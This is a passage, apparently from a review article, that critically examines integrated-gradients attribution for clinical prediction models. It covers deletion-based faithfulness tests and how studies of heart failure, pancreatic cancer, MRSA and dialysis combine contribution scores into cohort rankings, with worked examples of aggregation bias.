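|---|---|---|
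| Integrated gradients, sorted by absolute size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, sorted by signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |

Extrmask, which Enguehard also devised, learns both a mask that hides part of each record and a replacement for the hidden part. It did better than integrated gradients sorted by absolute size on the older test but worse on the cumulative measure. The two rows for integrated gradients use the same scores, sorted differently. Sorting by signed value puts the entries that support the prediction first, so their effects don't cancel. This alone raised the share of changed predictions from 2.6% to 14.5%, which supports Jang and colleagues' criticism of the older test.

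Comprehensiveness has the same problem. With 20% of the measurements masked, it was about 0.001 for integrated gradients, less than its standard error, and 0.234 for Extrmask. Integrated gradients had still found measurements that affected the prediction. When its top 50 were deleted one by one, the predicted risk changed by an average of about 0.3 percentage points each time, whether up or down.

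The cumulative measure has its own biases. Small changes caused by unusual records add up instead of cancelling. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its result by using the signs of its scores to alternate between entries that raise the risk and entries that lower it. The main experiments replace each deleted measurement with zero, the same value from which integrated gradients starts its path. Integrated gradients therefore gives a score of zero to any measurement that already equals zero and never deletes it early, while other methods may use early deletions on such entries, whose removal changes nothing.

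Replacing measurements with averages instead of zeros reduces this advantage. When 10% of the measurements were replaced with averages, integrated gradients had a CPD of 0.243, against 0.154 for Extrmask and 0.250 for GradSHAP, a related gradient method. With zeros, the figures were 0.549, 0.305 and 0.522. Integrated gradients therefore beat Extrmask with both replacements, but beat GradSHAP only with zeros.

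Jang and colleagues also used artificial data in which they knew which measurement determined the outcome at each moment. In one dataset, Extrmask and ContraLSP recovered these measurements better than integrated gradients, although they had lower values on the cumulative measure. ContraLSP had an average recall (the share of relevant measurements that a method finds) of 0.851, and integrated gradients 0.433. Jang and colleagues make the usual objection that the network may not have learned to use the measurements that generated the data. The objection is fair, but it also means that the experiment cannot settle which method is more faithful.

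### A path that keeps parts of the record

The same study changes integrated gradients itself, partly to avoid the unrealistic scaled-down records on the usual path. The measurements on that path also keep their proportions, so it never shows how the network responds when a value no longer fits those before and after it. TIMING, the method that Jang and colleagues propose, keeps random stretches of the record at their real values while the rest moves. With a mask M that is 1 for a moving measurement and 0 for a fixed one, the record at a fraction α of the way is

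αMx + (1 − M)x

A measurement's score is its value times the average gradient along such paths, taken over random masks in which that measurement moves. The method uses whole stretches because neighbouring values in a series are related. By default, it draws 50 stretches of 10 to 48 hours, each from one kind of measurement. To save time, it draws a new mask at every point of a single path instead of computing a full path for each mask.

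The diabetes example shows how this affects an interaction. If both codes move, the scores are the usual 1.5 for diabetes and 2.0 for weight loss. If the other code stays at its real value, they are 2.5 and 3.0, the same as from deletion. If each case occurs half the time, the averages are 2.0 and 2.5, which add up to 4.5, although the logit changed by only 3.5. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING gives up completeness, and argue that scoring each measurement in several contexts is worth the loss.

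The gain on hospital data was small. TIMING scored 0.366 on the cumulative measure and integrated gradients scored 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021 over five repetitions. Keeping single measurements fixed instead of whole stretches gave scores between 0.350 and 0.354. With averages as replacements, TIMING scored 0.177 and integrated gradients 0.172. The gain was much larger on some industrial data, such as boiler readings, where the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578. For patient records, these results support using ordinary integrated gradients more than they support replacing it.

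### Predictions every five minutes

Many intensive-care models make a new prediction at every time step, and each prediction has its own set of scores. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) studies a network that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps with 231 features each. Explaining every prediction with integrated gradients would produce about 940 million scores for one patient, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

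They applied 14 methods to two patients. The gradient methods' scores differed greatly between two neighbouring time steps during a circulatory failure, although a patient's condition should change little in five minutes. These methods also gave most of the credit to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones, so their scores would be of little use to someone looking for early warning signs.

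Yadav and Subbian regard both results as failures of the methods, but their evidence does not establish this, because they judged the maps by eye and did not test whether the network's output depended on the highlighted entries. A network that has the latest blood pressure may make little use of yesterday's, and its gradients may change quickly. If so, a faithful method should produce these maps. Replacing the earlier hours with typical values and running the network again would show whether the prediction depends on them.

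They recommend methods that learn a mask, including DynaMask and Extrmask, because their scores change smoothly and rise before the failure. Clinicians expect this pattern, which makes the scores more plausible. But DynaMask's training objective includes smoothness, so it would tend to produce smooth scores even for an erratic network. On the cumulative measure for MIMIC-III, DynaMask (0.052) and Extrmask (0.204) both did worse than integrated gradients.

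Some of the deletion methods also gave scores to measurements taken after the prediction. The network's attention mechanism blocks later time steps, so it could not have used these measurements, and the scores are clearly errors whatever one thinks about smoothness. They probably arise from how the software combines the outputs for different times. A model that makes a single prediction at an index date has no such outputs to combine.

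### Why the tests disagree

With so many tests in use, the same scores can pass one and fail another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this can happen even in a simple model where adding an entry never lowers the output. Their example has four entries, here called A to D, and an output of 20 when all four are present. Deleting A alone lowers the output by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. But A and B on their own produce an output of only 1, while B and C produce 7, and C and D produce 6. They compare three sets of scores that put different entries in the top two places:

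| Top two entries | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of scores is the best on one measure, and all three results correctly describe the same model. The infidelity column uses only single deletions, and the first set matches those four effects exactly. Keeping B and C preserves the most output. Deleting C and D removes the most, because A and B produce almost no output without them.

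Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such measures and find that they differ in the altered inputs they use, the response they score as good and how they combine the results. The measures fall into three families, which test whether the scores predict changes in the output (as infidelity does), whether the output depends on the selected entries (as comprehensiveness does), or whether those entries are enough to sustain it (as sufficiency does). They attribute the disagreement between measures mainly to the word "faithful", which does not specify what an explanation is meant to show, and only partly to measurement error. A list of important codes, for example, could mean that the prediction needs them or that they suffice for it. They conclude that the choice of test should depend on how the explanation will be used, and illustrate this with the reasons that American lenders must give when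 they refuse credit.

The same reasoning applies to patient records. If a doctor suspects that a code is a clerical error, the relevant test is to delete it. Sufficiency is the relevant measure for an auditor who wants a short list of codes that accounts for a high risk. None of these measures replaces running the model on a slightly different laboratory value to see how the risk would respond, as the impossibility theorems also imply.

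Averaging contribution scores over a cohort uses their size and sign as well as their order, so the relevant test is infidelity, with deletions chosen to resemble differences between real patients. The studies by Fan and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues provide the best clinical evidence for integrated gradients, but their main measures use the scores only to decide which entries to delete. If integrated gradients gave every patient's top code twice the score it should have, neither study would have detected the error.

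## What have researchers concluded from cohort scores?

Researchers have used cohort scores to rank predictors of death, to follow how the signs of a cancer change as diagnosis approaches, and to suggest risk factors that doctors underrate. They have no standard rule for combining thousands of contribution scores into one number per code, and the choice of rule partly determines which codes rank highest. Some studies average the scores, one adds them up, and another counts how often a code ranks near the top of a patient's history.

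### Predictors of death in heart failure

Some of the strongest conclusions come from Rao and colleagues, who built TRisk, a survival model for people with heart failure. They used the general-practice and hospital records of 403,534 English patients with a median age of 79, training the model on 304,152 and testing it on the other 99,382. Each patient had one index date, picked at random between the first heart-failure diagnosis and the end of follow-up. TRisk reached a C-index of 0.845 for death within 36 months, compared with 0.728 for an established heart-failure score adapted to routine records. The C-index is the probability that, of two patients, a model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner.

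To find out which entries mattered most, Rao and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the test patients. If A_nt is the contribution score of entry t in the history of patient n, the cohort score of code c is

S_c = average over patients n of max A_nt, taken over the entries t that hold code c

A patient with four pneumonia codes counts once, with the highest of the four scores. Rao and colleagues kept only codes found in at least 1% of patients, which is about 990 people in the English test group.

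The researchers write that they averaged scores "across the cohort", which doesn't specify whether patients without a code count as zeros or are left out. The results suggest that they averaged only over patients with the code. If the other patients counted as zeros, a code found in 2% of patients would need scores 25 times as high, among the patients who have it, to rank equally with a code found in half of them. Cardiac arrest ranks highest, though it is unlikely to be common among living patients.

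Rao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21,767 heart-failure patients from a Boston hospital, taken from MIMIC-IV, using 60% of them (about 13,000) as the test group. Cardiac arrest and cancer that has spread to the lung were the top two codes in both countries. Five more codes appeared in both top tens: liver failure, respiratory failure, lung inflammation from inhaled food or vomit, cancer that has spread to bone or bone marrow, and cancer that began in the lung. The pattern was similar for men and women.

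The seven shared codes are one reason Rao and colleagues believe that TRisk "captures generalisable clinical patterns rather than dataset-specific artefacts". How strongly the overlap supports this depends on which network they explained in Boston. They tested three: the English model unchanged, a model trained from scratch on about 8,700 Boston patients, and the English model with further training on those same patients. The third did best, with a C-index of 0.802. Rao and colleagues do not specify in the main article which one produced the Boston ranking. If it was the network trained from scratch, that network found the seven codes independently. If it was either of the others, both rankings draw on what one network learned in England, and the overlap mainly shows that this network responds to the same codes in two groups of patients.

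The scores also rose with the patient's age when the code first appeared. They were modest for people in their fifties, higher for those in their sixties and highest from 70 onwards, with the steepest rise for cardiac arrest, liver failure and respiratory conditions. TRisk may assign more risk to a cardiac arrest in an older person, but the way the scores were calculated could also explain the pattern, for either of two reasons. If the path started from zeros in the vector that merges code, age and visit, each entry's score would include the contribution of age itself. If the scores are in units of probability, they could rise because the same step in the logit adds more to a risk of 30% than to one of 5%. The main article gives neither the reference input nor the exact output that the scores divide, so a reader cannot rule out either explanation.

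Codes that first appeared within a year of the index date typically scored two to three times as high as codes that first appeared five to ten years before it. Cancers were the exception, keeping a clear positive contribution even when first recorded more than ten years before the index date. Rao and colleagues suggest that cancer may cause lasting inflammation, or that earlier chemotherapy and radiotherapy may have damaged the heart, and they call for studies to test these ideas.

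However, they sorted patients by the first appearance of a code but took the highest score from any of its appearances. If lung cancer enters a patient's record eleven years before the index date and again two months before it, the patient belongs in the group for cancers more than ten years old, although the recent entry probably supplies the score. Doctors are likely to enter a cancer code again at follow-up visits or after a relapse, so some of the persistence may come from recent entries. Sorting by the date of the entry that supplied the score would show whether it does. The Boston data can add little because the admissions run only from 2008 to 2019, so few patients there can have had a cancer code more than ten years before their index date.

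Rao and colleagues also think their findings "directly explain the drivers" of TRisk's advantage over conventional models, which leave out cancers and liver failure. One of their own comparisons makes this doubtful. They gave a random survival forest, a method built from many decision trees, the same codes as TRisk: 2,639 for diagnoses, 633 for drugs and 852 for procedures. The forest could use every cancer code, but its C-index was only 0.754, much closer to the conventional score's 0.728 than to TRisk's 0.845. It did not receive the order of events, so most of TRisk's advantage may come from timing or from the design of the network. Retraining TRisk without the cancer codes would test the claim directly, but the experiments in the main article instead remove parts of the network or of its training procedure.

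The main article also reports no deletion test or other check of faithfulness. Rao and colleagues rely on evidence of plausibility, namely the overlap between the countries and the contribution of established risk factors to predicted risk in both, which they say gives the analysis "face validity".

### Early signs of pancreatic cancer

Doctors find about 80% of pancreatic cancers at an advanced stage, so researchers hope to use cohort scores to find earlier signs. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained networks on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million Danes, 23,985 of whom developed the disease. They also used records from about 3 million US veterans, including nearly 3,900 cases. Their best Danish model was a transformer with an area under the ROC curve of 0.879 for predicting cancer within 36 months.

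Placido and colleagues cut each patient's record at several dates, so that one person supplied several histories of different lengths. They then explained the 36-month prediction for histories of people who went on to develop the cancer, and sorted these into four groups by the time left until diagnosis: 0–6, 6–12, 12–24 and 24–36 months. Within each group the cohort score is a plain sum,

S_c = Σ_n Σ_t A_nt

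where n runs over the histories and t over the entries that hold code c. A code that appears five times in a history adds five scores to the total, and a patient with several histories in the group adds scores from each.

In the last six months before diagnosis, the leading codes included jaundice, disease of the bile ducts, abdominal pain, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs. Many of these are symptoms of the cancer itself. Diabetes contributed more the further back from diagnosis the codes were recorded, and gallstones and acid reflux also featured. Placido and colleagues suggest that gallstones might inflame the pancreas, and that drugs taken for acid reflux raise the level of gastrin, a hormone that might affect the pancreas. The ranking for the veterans partly overlapped with this one, as both included jaundice, diabetes, abdominal pain and other disorders of the pancreas.

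Two of their experiments support parts of this account without using integrated gradients. When they trained the network without the diagnoses from the last 12 months before the cancer, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.879 to 0.827, so late symptoms help the prediction. The area was also lower, at 0.838, when they gave the network only 23 known risk factors, so codes outside that list help too. Neither experiment shows which individual codes matter.

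The shift from jaundice to diabetes is harder to interpret. The scores explain the same output for all four groups, but the groups' records differ. Many people have a jaundice code shortly before the diagnosis, but few have one two years earlier. A sum grows with the number of entries, so diabetes can rank higher even if the network gives no single diabetes code more weight than before.

The choice of patients also limits what the ranking can be used for. Placido and colleagues propose a screening programme that would pick the 1,000 people at highest risk out of a million. They estimate that about 320 of them would develop the cancer, so the other 680 or so would be false alarms. A hospital would want to know which codes caused these false alarms, but the cohort scores include only people who did develop the cancer.

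Placido and colleagues caution that a predictive code need not be a cause. But they treat positive and negative scores as signs of positive and negative correlation with the cancer, which the method does not justify. As in the earlier example of the blood test for dehydration, a code can have a score without being correlated with the disease.

In the preprint *PANCDetect*, Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for diabetes from a model trained on American insurance claims. They identified 113,518 patients with pancreatic cancer and matched them with controls of the same sex, age and region, aiming for five controls per case. They trained a separate network for each of five intervals before diagnosis, from 6 to 60 months, and removed all records that fell within the interval. To create the embeddings, they used a general-purpose language model to process a written description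 of each code. The reference input was a zero embedding.

Type 2 diabetes ranked first and a group of pancreatic diseases other than acute pancreatitis ranked second at every interval. Abdominal pain ranked lower at longer intervals and had left the top ten by 60 months. A personal or family history of cancer appeared repeatedly. The scores shrank as the interval grew, and accuracy also fell, from an area under the ROC curve of 0.812 at 6 months to 0.735 at 60 months. Each interval has its own network and its own set of patients, so a change in rank can come from a difference in the network or in the patients.

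Jin and colleagues report that they "aggregated" the scores but do not give the rule in the main article. They call the leading codes risk factors and regard published epidemiology as "strong external evidence" for the attributions. As with the asthma model of Du and colleagues, this agreement mainly shows that the ranking is plausible. Matching also affected which factors could appear in the ranking. Because cases and controls had the same ages, the networks had little to learn from age, although it is a major risk factor for this cancer.

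### Counting high ranks instead of adding scores

Summing contribution scores across patients favours codes that many patients have. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, tried to avoid this with a rule based on ranks. Their team, which shares members with that of Placido and colleagues, extended the earlier model to include drugs. They used the records of 15.9 million veterans and trained the network on 210,848 of them, including 18,126 with the most common form of pancreatic cancer. They left out all entries from the three months before a cancer diagnosis. The model predicted cancer within 36 months with an area under the ROC curve of 0.822 using diagnoses and drugs, 0.789 using diagnoses alone and 0.763 using drugs alone.

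Within each history, Zheng and colleagues marked the 10% of entries with the highest contribution scores, which means 20 entries in a history of 200. They then counted how often each code was among the marked entries and divided by how often it occurred at all. The most natural reading of their description is

R_c = (occurrences of c in the top 10% of a history) / (all occurrences of c)

They applied the rule to the 1,000 histories with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest, all from the training data. The published ranking is for the high-risk patients:

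| Rank | Diagnoses | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure | Lisinopril |
| 2 | Diabetes | Simvastatin |
| 3 | Disorders of blood fats and metabolism | Hydrochlorothiazide |
| 4 | Acute pancreatitis | Aspirin |
| 5 | Chronic ischaemic heart disease | Metformin |

Dividing by frequency was meant to stop codes from leading the list merely because they are common, so it is surprising that high blood pressure, one of the most common diagnoses in older men, ranks first. The network may have used it more consistently than acute pancreatitis, a disease of the organ in question. But the article's table lists only ranks, without the fractions behind them, so readers cannot tell how far apart the codes are or how well the correction worked.

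Many entries in the two columns also reflect the same conditions. Lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide lower blood pressure, simvastatin lowers blood fats and metformin treats diabetes. Zheng and colleagues recognise this and regard the drugs as markers of underlying disease rather than causes. Metformin's ranking supports this view. It ranks fifth among drugs in the patients at highest risk, presumably because it marks them as diabetic, even though the paper cites evidence that metformin is associated with a lower risk of pancreatic cancer.

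They chose the extremes because they expected scores from patients at middling risk to be uninformative, and those from the patients at highest risk "to look reasonable". Confident predictions may well be easier to explain. But choosing patients for this reason also favours plausible explanations, and it leaves out the people near a screening threshold, for whom the reasons matter most. A ranking from 1,000 histories at the top of the risk scale describes how the network treats unusual patients.

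Zheng and colleagues warn that integrated gradients does not isolate the effect of a feature, because each score depends on the other entries in the history. They believe the predictive power comes from the codes in combination. The other pancreatic studies do not include this warning.

Diabetes ranks high in all three pancreatic cancer studies, even though they used different combining rules and populations. This is fair evidence that networks trained to predict this cancer use diabetes codes, but it would be stronger if any of the studies had deleted those codes and measured the change in predicted risk. The rankings agree less on other codes. For example, jaundice ranks first near diagnosis in the 2023 study but is missing from the top ten in the 2025 study of veterans. Excluding the last three months probably explains some of this difference, but the studies also differ in patients, inputs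 and combining rules, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

### A cohort median with a warning

In the most cautious of these studies, *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture*, Nigo, Rasmy and colleagues (2024) predicted whether a patient would test positive within two weeks for MRSA, a bacterium that resists most penicillin-like antibiotics. They trained a recurrent network on 26,233 patients from a Houston hospital system and tested the approach on 152,979 from Boston. The area under the ROC curve was 0.911 in Houston and 0.859 in Boston, slightly better than a method based on decision trees.

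Nigo and colleagues calculated the median contribution score of each frequent feature. Among admission diagnoses, skin abscesses and boils scored high, as a doctor would expect with this bacterium. Some common antibiotics given earlier also scored high in both hospital systems, but the researchers found these scores hard to interpret clinically.

In their methods section, they recommend the scores mainly for explaining an individual patient's prediction and "not for inferring population-level risk factors", a warning that would have helped the other studies. Their reason is that contribution scores differ from logistic regression coefficients and from importance measures such as SHAP. The contrast with coefficients is sound, because a coefficient is the same for every patient and a contribution score is not. The contrast with SHAP is weaker, since SHAP also begins with one score per patient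 and researchers usually average those to rank features.

The antibiotics better support the warning. Doctors often give vancomycin because they suspect MRSA. In the Houston data, patients in the MRSA group had received it for about 3.4 days each before prediction, compared with about 0.9 days in the other group. A network that predicts MRSA from vancomycin may therefore be relying on the doctor's suspicion. Nigo and colleagues note more generally that an input can stand in for some other event. They also mention that a feature's contribution varies with the patient and the timing of the event, which a single median cannot show.

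The researchers did not entirely follow their own advice. Their article still presents the medians as evidence that the model "successfully identified clinically important features". They consider individual explanations the proper use of the method, but their check of those explanations was a review of ten patients' scores.

### Importance without direction

The fifth rule ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to fill gaps in intensive-care records. Laboratories measure blood values only every few hours, so the team trained a separate model for each of 18 blood values to estimate it hourly. They then tested whether these estimates improved a recurrent network that used data from the first 12 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient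 would later need dialysis or a similar treatment for failing kidneys. Of 62,804 stays in MIMIC-IV, 2,129 led to such treatment.

The area under the ROC curve was 0.951 with the estimates and 0.923 when the network received the last measured value instead. Among patients admitted from 2020 to 2022, the figures were 0.944 and 0.878.

To rank the inputs, Mamandipoor and colleagues first added up the signed scores of each input over the 12 hours, then took the absolute value of that total, and finally averaged over the N patients:

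S_i = (1/N) × Σ_n |Σ_t A_nit|

where A_nit is the score of input i at hour t in patient n. Scores of opposite sign cancel between hours but not between patients. The leading laboratory values included the anion gap (a measure of acid in the blood), creatinine, calcium, haemoglobin, chloride and bicarbonate.

Mamandipoor and colleagues describe the results as relative measures of importance and make no claim about risk factors. This is appropriate because the rule they used removes the direction of each contribution. The ranking therefore cannot show whether high or low calcium raised the predicted risk, or whether high calcium raised it in some patients and low calcium in others.

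The ranking is hard to interpret even as a measure of importance. Laboratories calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, so three of the leading inputs carry overlapping information, and training may have divided the credit among them by chance. The hourly values are also estimates from other models, which used data such as fluid balance, drugs and ventilator settings. Some of the information in an estimated creatinine value may come from these other data, but the score is assigned to creatinine.

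### The rules side by side

The reference input also varies between studies, and some don't specify it. Jin and colleagues report using zeros, and Mamandipoor and colleagues mention an all-zero sequence as an example. Zheng and colleagues describe their reference only as uninformative. The main articles on TRisk, the 2023 pancreatic model and MRSA do not specify one, so anyone reproducing those three rankings would have to guess what each patient was compared with.

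| Study | Prediction | Histories used | Combining rule | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Death in heart failure | All test patients, for codes found in at least 1% | Highest score where a code repeats, then the mean | The model's decision-making, and underappreciated risk factors |
| Placido and colleagues | Pancreatic cancer within 36 months | Only people who developed the cancer, grouped by time to diagnosis | Sum over all entries and histories | Correlations that need not be causal |
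| Jin and colleagues | Pancreatic cancer, at five intervals | Not specified in the main article | "Aggregated", with no rule given | Risk factors |
| Zheng and colleagues | Pancreatic cancer within 36 months | The 1,000 training histories at highest risk and the 1,000 at lowest | Times in a history's top 10%, divided by overall frequency | Clinical hypotheses; codes matter in combination |
| Nigo and colleagues | Positive MRSA culture within two weeks | Patients in the cohort, for frequent features | Median | Overall importance, but not population-level risk factors |
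| Mamandipoor and colleagues | Dialysis or similar treatment | Intensive-care stays | Sum over 12 hours, absolute value, then the mean | Relative importance |

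## What does averaging keep, and what does it lose?

All of these combining rules replace thousands of contribution scores with one number per code. The effect is easiest to follow in a cohort small enough to calculate by hand. Take the earlier cancer model,

logit = −4 + 0.5d + w + 2dw

where d is diabetes and w is weight loss, and apply it to 200 invented patients with an empty history as the reference input.

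| Patients | Number | Change in logit | Diabetes score | Weight-loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither code | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes only | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both codes | 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average over all 200 | | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average over carriers | | | 0.60 | 2.00 |

Averages over the whole cohort still satisfy completeness (0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40). This holds for any model, as long as patients without a code count as zeros for that code. The averages over carriers don't add up to anything useful, because 0.60 is an average over 100 people and 2.00 is an average over ten of them.

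Averaging also reduces some errors. If random errors affect each patient's score independently, the error in an average over 1,000 carriers is about 32 times smaller than in a single score. Averaging does not reduce errors that shift every score by the same amount. With ten integration steps, for example, the diabetes score is 0.1 too high in every patient who has both codes, so the average over those patients is also 0.1 too high.

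In a model without interactions on the logit scale, averaging over carriers loses no information. If the formula were −4 + 0.5d + w, the gradient for diabetes would be 0.5 everywhere, so every carrier would score 0.5 and the average would equal the coefficient. This condition is strict for a clinical sequence model because it also rules out a code counting for more in older patients or when it is recent.

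The result also requires a reference input without the code. Expected gradients uses real patients as references. If 10% of them had diabetes, each patient with the code would score 0.45 in this simpler model and everyone else would score −0.05. When the cohort serves as its own reference, these scores average zero across the cohort, so researchers have to average only over patients with the code or take absolute values before averaging.

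### An average that describes nobody

The model in the table has an interaction. Ninety of the 100 diabetes carriers score 0.5 and ten score 1.5, so the average is 0.6, a score that no patient has. A model with a coefficient of 0.6 and no interaction would give the same average.

The average also depends on who is in the cohort. In a second hospital, where half of the patients with diabetes have lost weight, the same model would give diabetes an average of 1.0. A reader comparing the two hospitals might think they used different models.

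Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call this problem aggregation bias. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day has one effect on working days and another on days off, so the average curve over all days shows neither pattern clearly. They also warn that a bias the model has learned can be visible in individual explanations but disappear in the average, so an auditor who reads only the ranking could miss it.

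The median, which Nigo and colleagues used for MRSA, avoids reporting a score that no patient has. In this cohort the median is 0.5, which is correct for 90 carriers but does not reflect the ten for whom diabetes matters most.

### Scores that cancel

Suppose that a drug m raises the predicted risk, except in patients with a condition k, in whom it lowers it:

logit = −3 + m − 4mk

A patient who takes the drug and does not have the condition gets a score of 1 for the drug. In a patient with both, the gradient for the drug is 1 − 4α along the path, which averages to a score of −1, and the condition scores −2. If the two groups are equally large, the drug's average score is 0, the same as for a drug that the network ignores. But removing this drug from the record would lower the logit by 1 in patients without the condition and raise it by 3 in patients with it.

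The median does worse here. If 51 of 100 carriers score +1 and 49 score −1, the median is +1. If two of the carriers who scored +1 had scored −1 instead, the median would be −1.

The average absolute value, which Mamandipoor and colleagues used for their dialysis model, is 1. It shows that the drug matters, but it would also be 1 if the drug scored +1 in every carrier or −1 in every carrier. Taking absolute values also makes noise look like importance. If an irrelevant code's scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average absolute score is 0.4.

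Even an average absolute score of exactly zero doesn't prove that a network ignores a code. Take the earlier formula

logit = −4 + 2h + 2b − 4hb

for heart failure h and bisoprolol b, and suppose that doctors prescribe bisoprolol only to patients with heart failure. Every carrier of bisoprolol then has both codes, so the drug always scores 0, although deleting it would raise the logit by 2.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports the same failure in SHAP values, which researchers often average in this way to decide which inputs to drop. Its example is a function of two inputs, with all the data on a ring. The first input has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the output clearly varies with it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the function on combinations of values that lie off the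 ring, and the outputs there can offset the real effect. In the heart-failure example, the combination missing from the data is bisoprolol without heart failure.

They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that every combination can occur. Some shuffled patients would then take bisoprolol without having heart failure and score 2 for it, so the average would no longer be zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average absolute value after shuffling does justify dropping the input, but the proof covers SHAP, not integrated gradients. Shuffling the codes of patient histories would also create many unrealistic records, a drawback shared by deletion tests.

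### Carriers or the whole cohort

In the table, diabetes ranks above weight loss when the average is over all 200 patients (0.30 against 0.10) and below it when the average is over carriers (0.60 against 2.00). The two averages are related by

average over the cohort = share of carriers × average over carriers

A code that scores 2 in the 1% of patients who have it averages 2 over those carriers and 0.02 over the cohort. A code that scores 0.1 but appears in half of all records averages 0.05 over the cohort. Cohort averages can therefore rank common codes with small effects above rare, serious ones, which rank higher when scores are averaged over carriers only.

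An auditor needs the average over patients who have the cardiac arrest code to see how the network responds to it, and the average over the whole cohort to see how much of the population's predicted risk comes from it. Either number is enough if the researchers also report how many patients have the code, because a reader can then calculate the other.

Averages over carriers are also noisy when the carriers are few. If scores for a code have a standard deviation of 1, the average over ten carriers is typically off by about 0.3, and the average over 1,000 carriers by about 0.03. When several thousand codes are ranked by their averages, rare codes whose averages are too high by chance tend to rise to the top. Requiring a minimum share of patients to carry a code, such as the 1% that Rao and colleagues required, limits this in a large cohort but does less in a small one.

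### The same code at different levels of risk

Suppose a code adds 1 to the logit of everyone who has it. Without the code, a younger patient's logit is −4 and an older patient's is −1. The code raises the younger patient's probability by 0.03, from 0.018 to 0.047, and the older patient's by 0.23, from 0.27 to 0.50.

If the researchers compute scores on the probability scale and keep age in the reference input, the older patient's score is nearly eight times the younger patient's. If age also changes along the path, a rise of 0.48 is split between age and the older patient's code. Age contributes three units to the logit and the code one, so the code gets a quarter of the rise, 0.12, which is still about four times the younger patient's score. The network uses the code in the same way in both patients, so the scale alone can produce a rise in scores with age like the one in TRisk.

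The effect reverses at very high risk. From a logit of 2, the same code adds only 0.07 to the probability. An average of probability scores therefore depends most on the carriers whose predicted risk is near 50%, and least on those almost certain to live or die.

Codes can also swap ranks between the logit and probability scales. Suppose that code A adds 1 to the logit and appears mostly in patients who start at −1, while code B adds 1.5 and appears mostly in patients who start at −4. B ranks first on the logit scale, but on the probability scale A scores 0.23 and B only 0.06. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports such a reordering when it rescales real Shapley values from log-odds to probabilities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives the reason for a model that is linear in the log-odds. A feature's Shapley value in such a model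 depends on the values of all the other features on the probability scale, but on none of them on the log-odds scale.

Averaging on the logit scale avoids this. Researchers with a survival model can convert the risk at their chosen horizon into a logit before computing the scores.

### Several entries for one code

Many codes appear more than once in a history, so a researcher has to combine the entries within each patient before averaging over patients. Suppose four pneumonia entries in one record score +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Their sum is 0.2, their mean is 0.05 and the highest is 0.5. Only the sum preserves completeness. The highest score, which Rao and colleagues used, leaves out the two entries that lowered the output.

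The highest score also tends to grow with the number of entries, even when the code has no effect. For draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. If an irrelevant code's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score will average 0 in patients with one entry and about 0.31 in patients with ten. Taking the highest score therefore favours chronic diseases and repeat prescriptions over events that doctors record once. It also makes protective codes look weaker than they are, because the highest score for a code that lowers risk is the one closest to zero.

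Taking the highest score can also understate the effect of a diagnosis that was recorded several times. Suppose that a network responds only to whether a patient has ever had pneumonia, which adds 0.8 to the logit. In a record with four interchangeable entries, symmetry and completeness give each entry 0.2. The highest score is then 0.2 for this patient and 0.8 for a patient with a single entry, although pneumonia had the same effect on both predictions. The sum is 0.8 for both patients. Summing is the better choice within a patient because it measures the entries' combined contribution, but the sum can still be large simply because a network counts how often doctors recorded something.

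### Leaving out the patients who stayed well

Placido and colleagues combined scores only from people who later developed pancreatic cancer. To see what such a choice can do, reverse the signs in the drug example:

logit = −3 − m + 4mk

The drug now scores −1 in patients without the condition and +1 in patients with it. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug, 100 of them have the condition, and the model's predictions are correct.

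| Patients taking the drug | Number | Drug score | Probability | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 900 | −1 | 0.018 | 16 |
| With the condition | 100 | +1 | 0.500 | 50 |

The average score is −0.8 over all 1,000 patients but about +0.5 over the 66 who develop the disease. Someone who saw only those 66 patients would conclude that the drug usually raises the predicted risk, although it lowers the predicted risk for nine in ten of the full 1,000.

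Selecting cases affects averages even without an interaction. Suppose another drug always lowers the logit by 1, from −3 to −4, and half of a cohort of 2,000 take it. About 47 of the patients without the drug develop the disease, and 18 of those who take it. The drug's average score is −0.50 over the whole cohort but −0.28 over the cases, because fewer of its users develop the disease. Averaging over only the patients who take the drug would give −1 in both groups, but a sum or an average over all the cases makes protective codes look less important. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted risk, as Zheng and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

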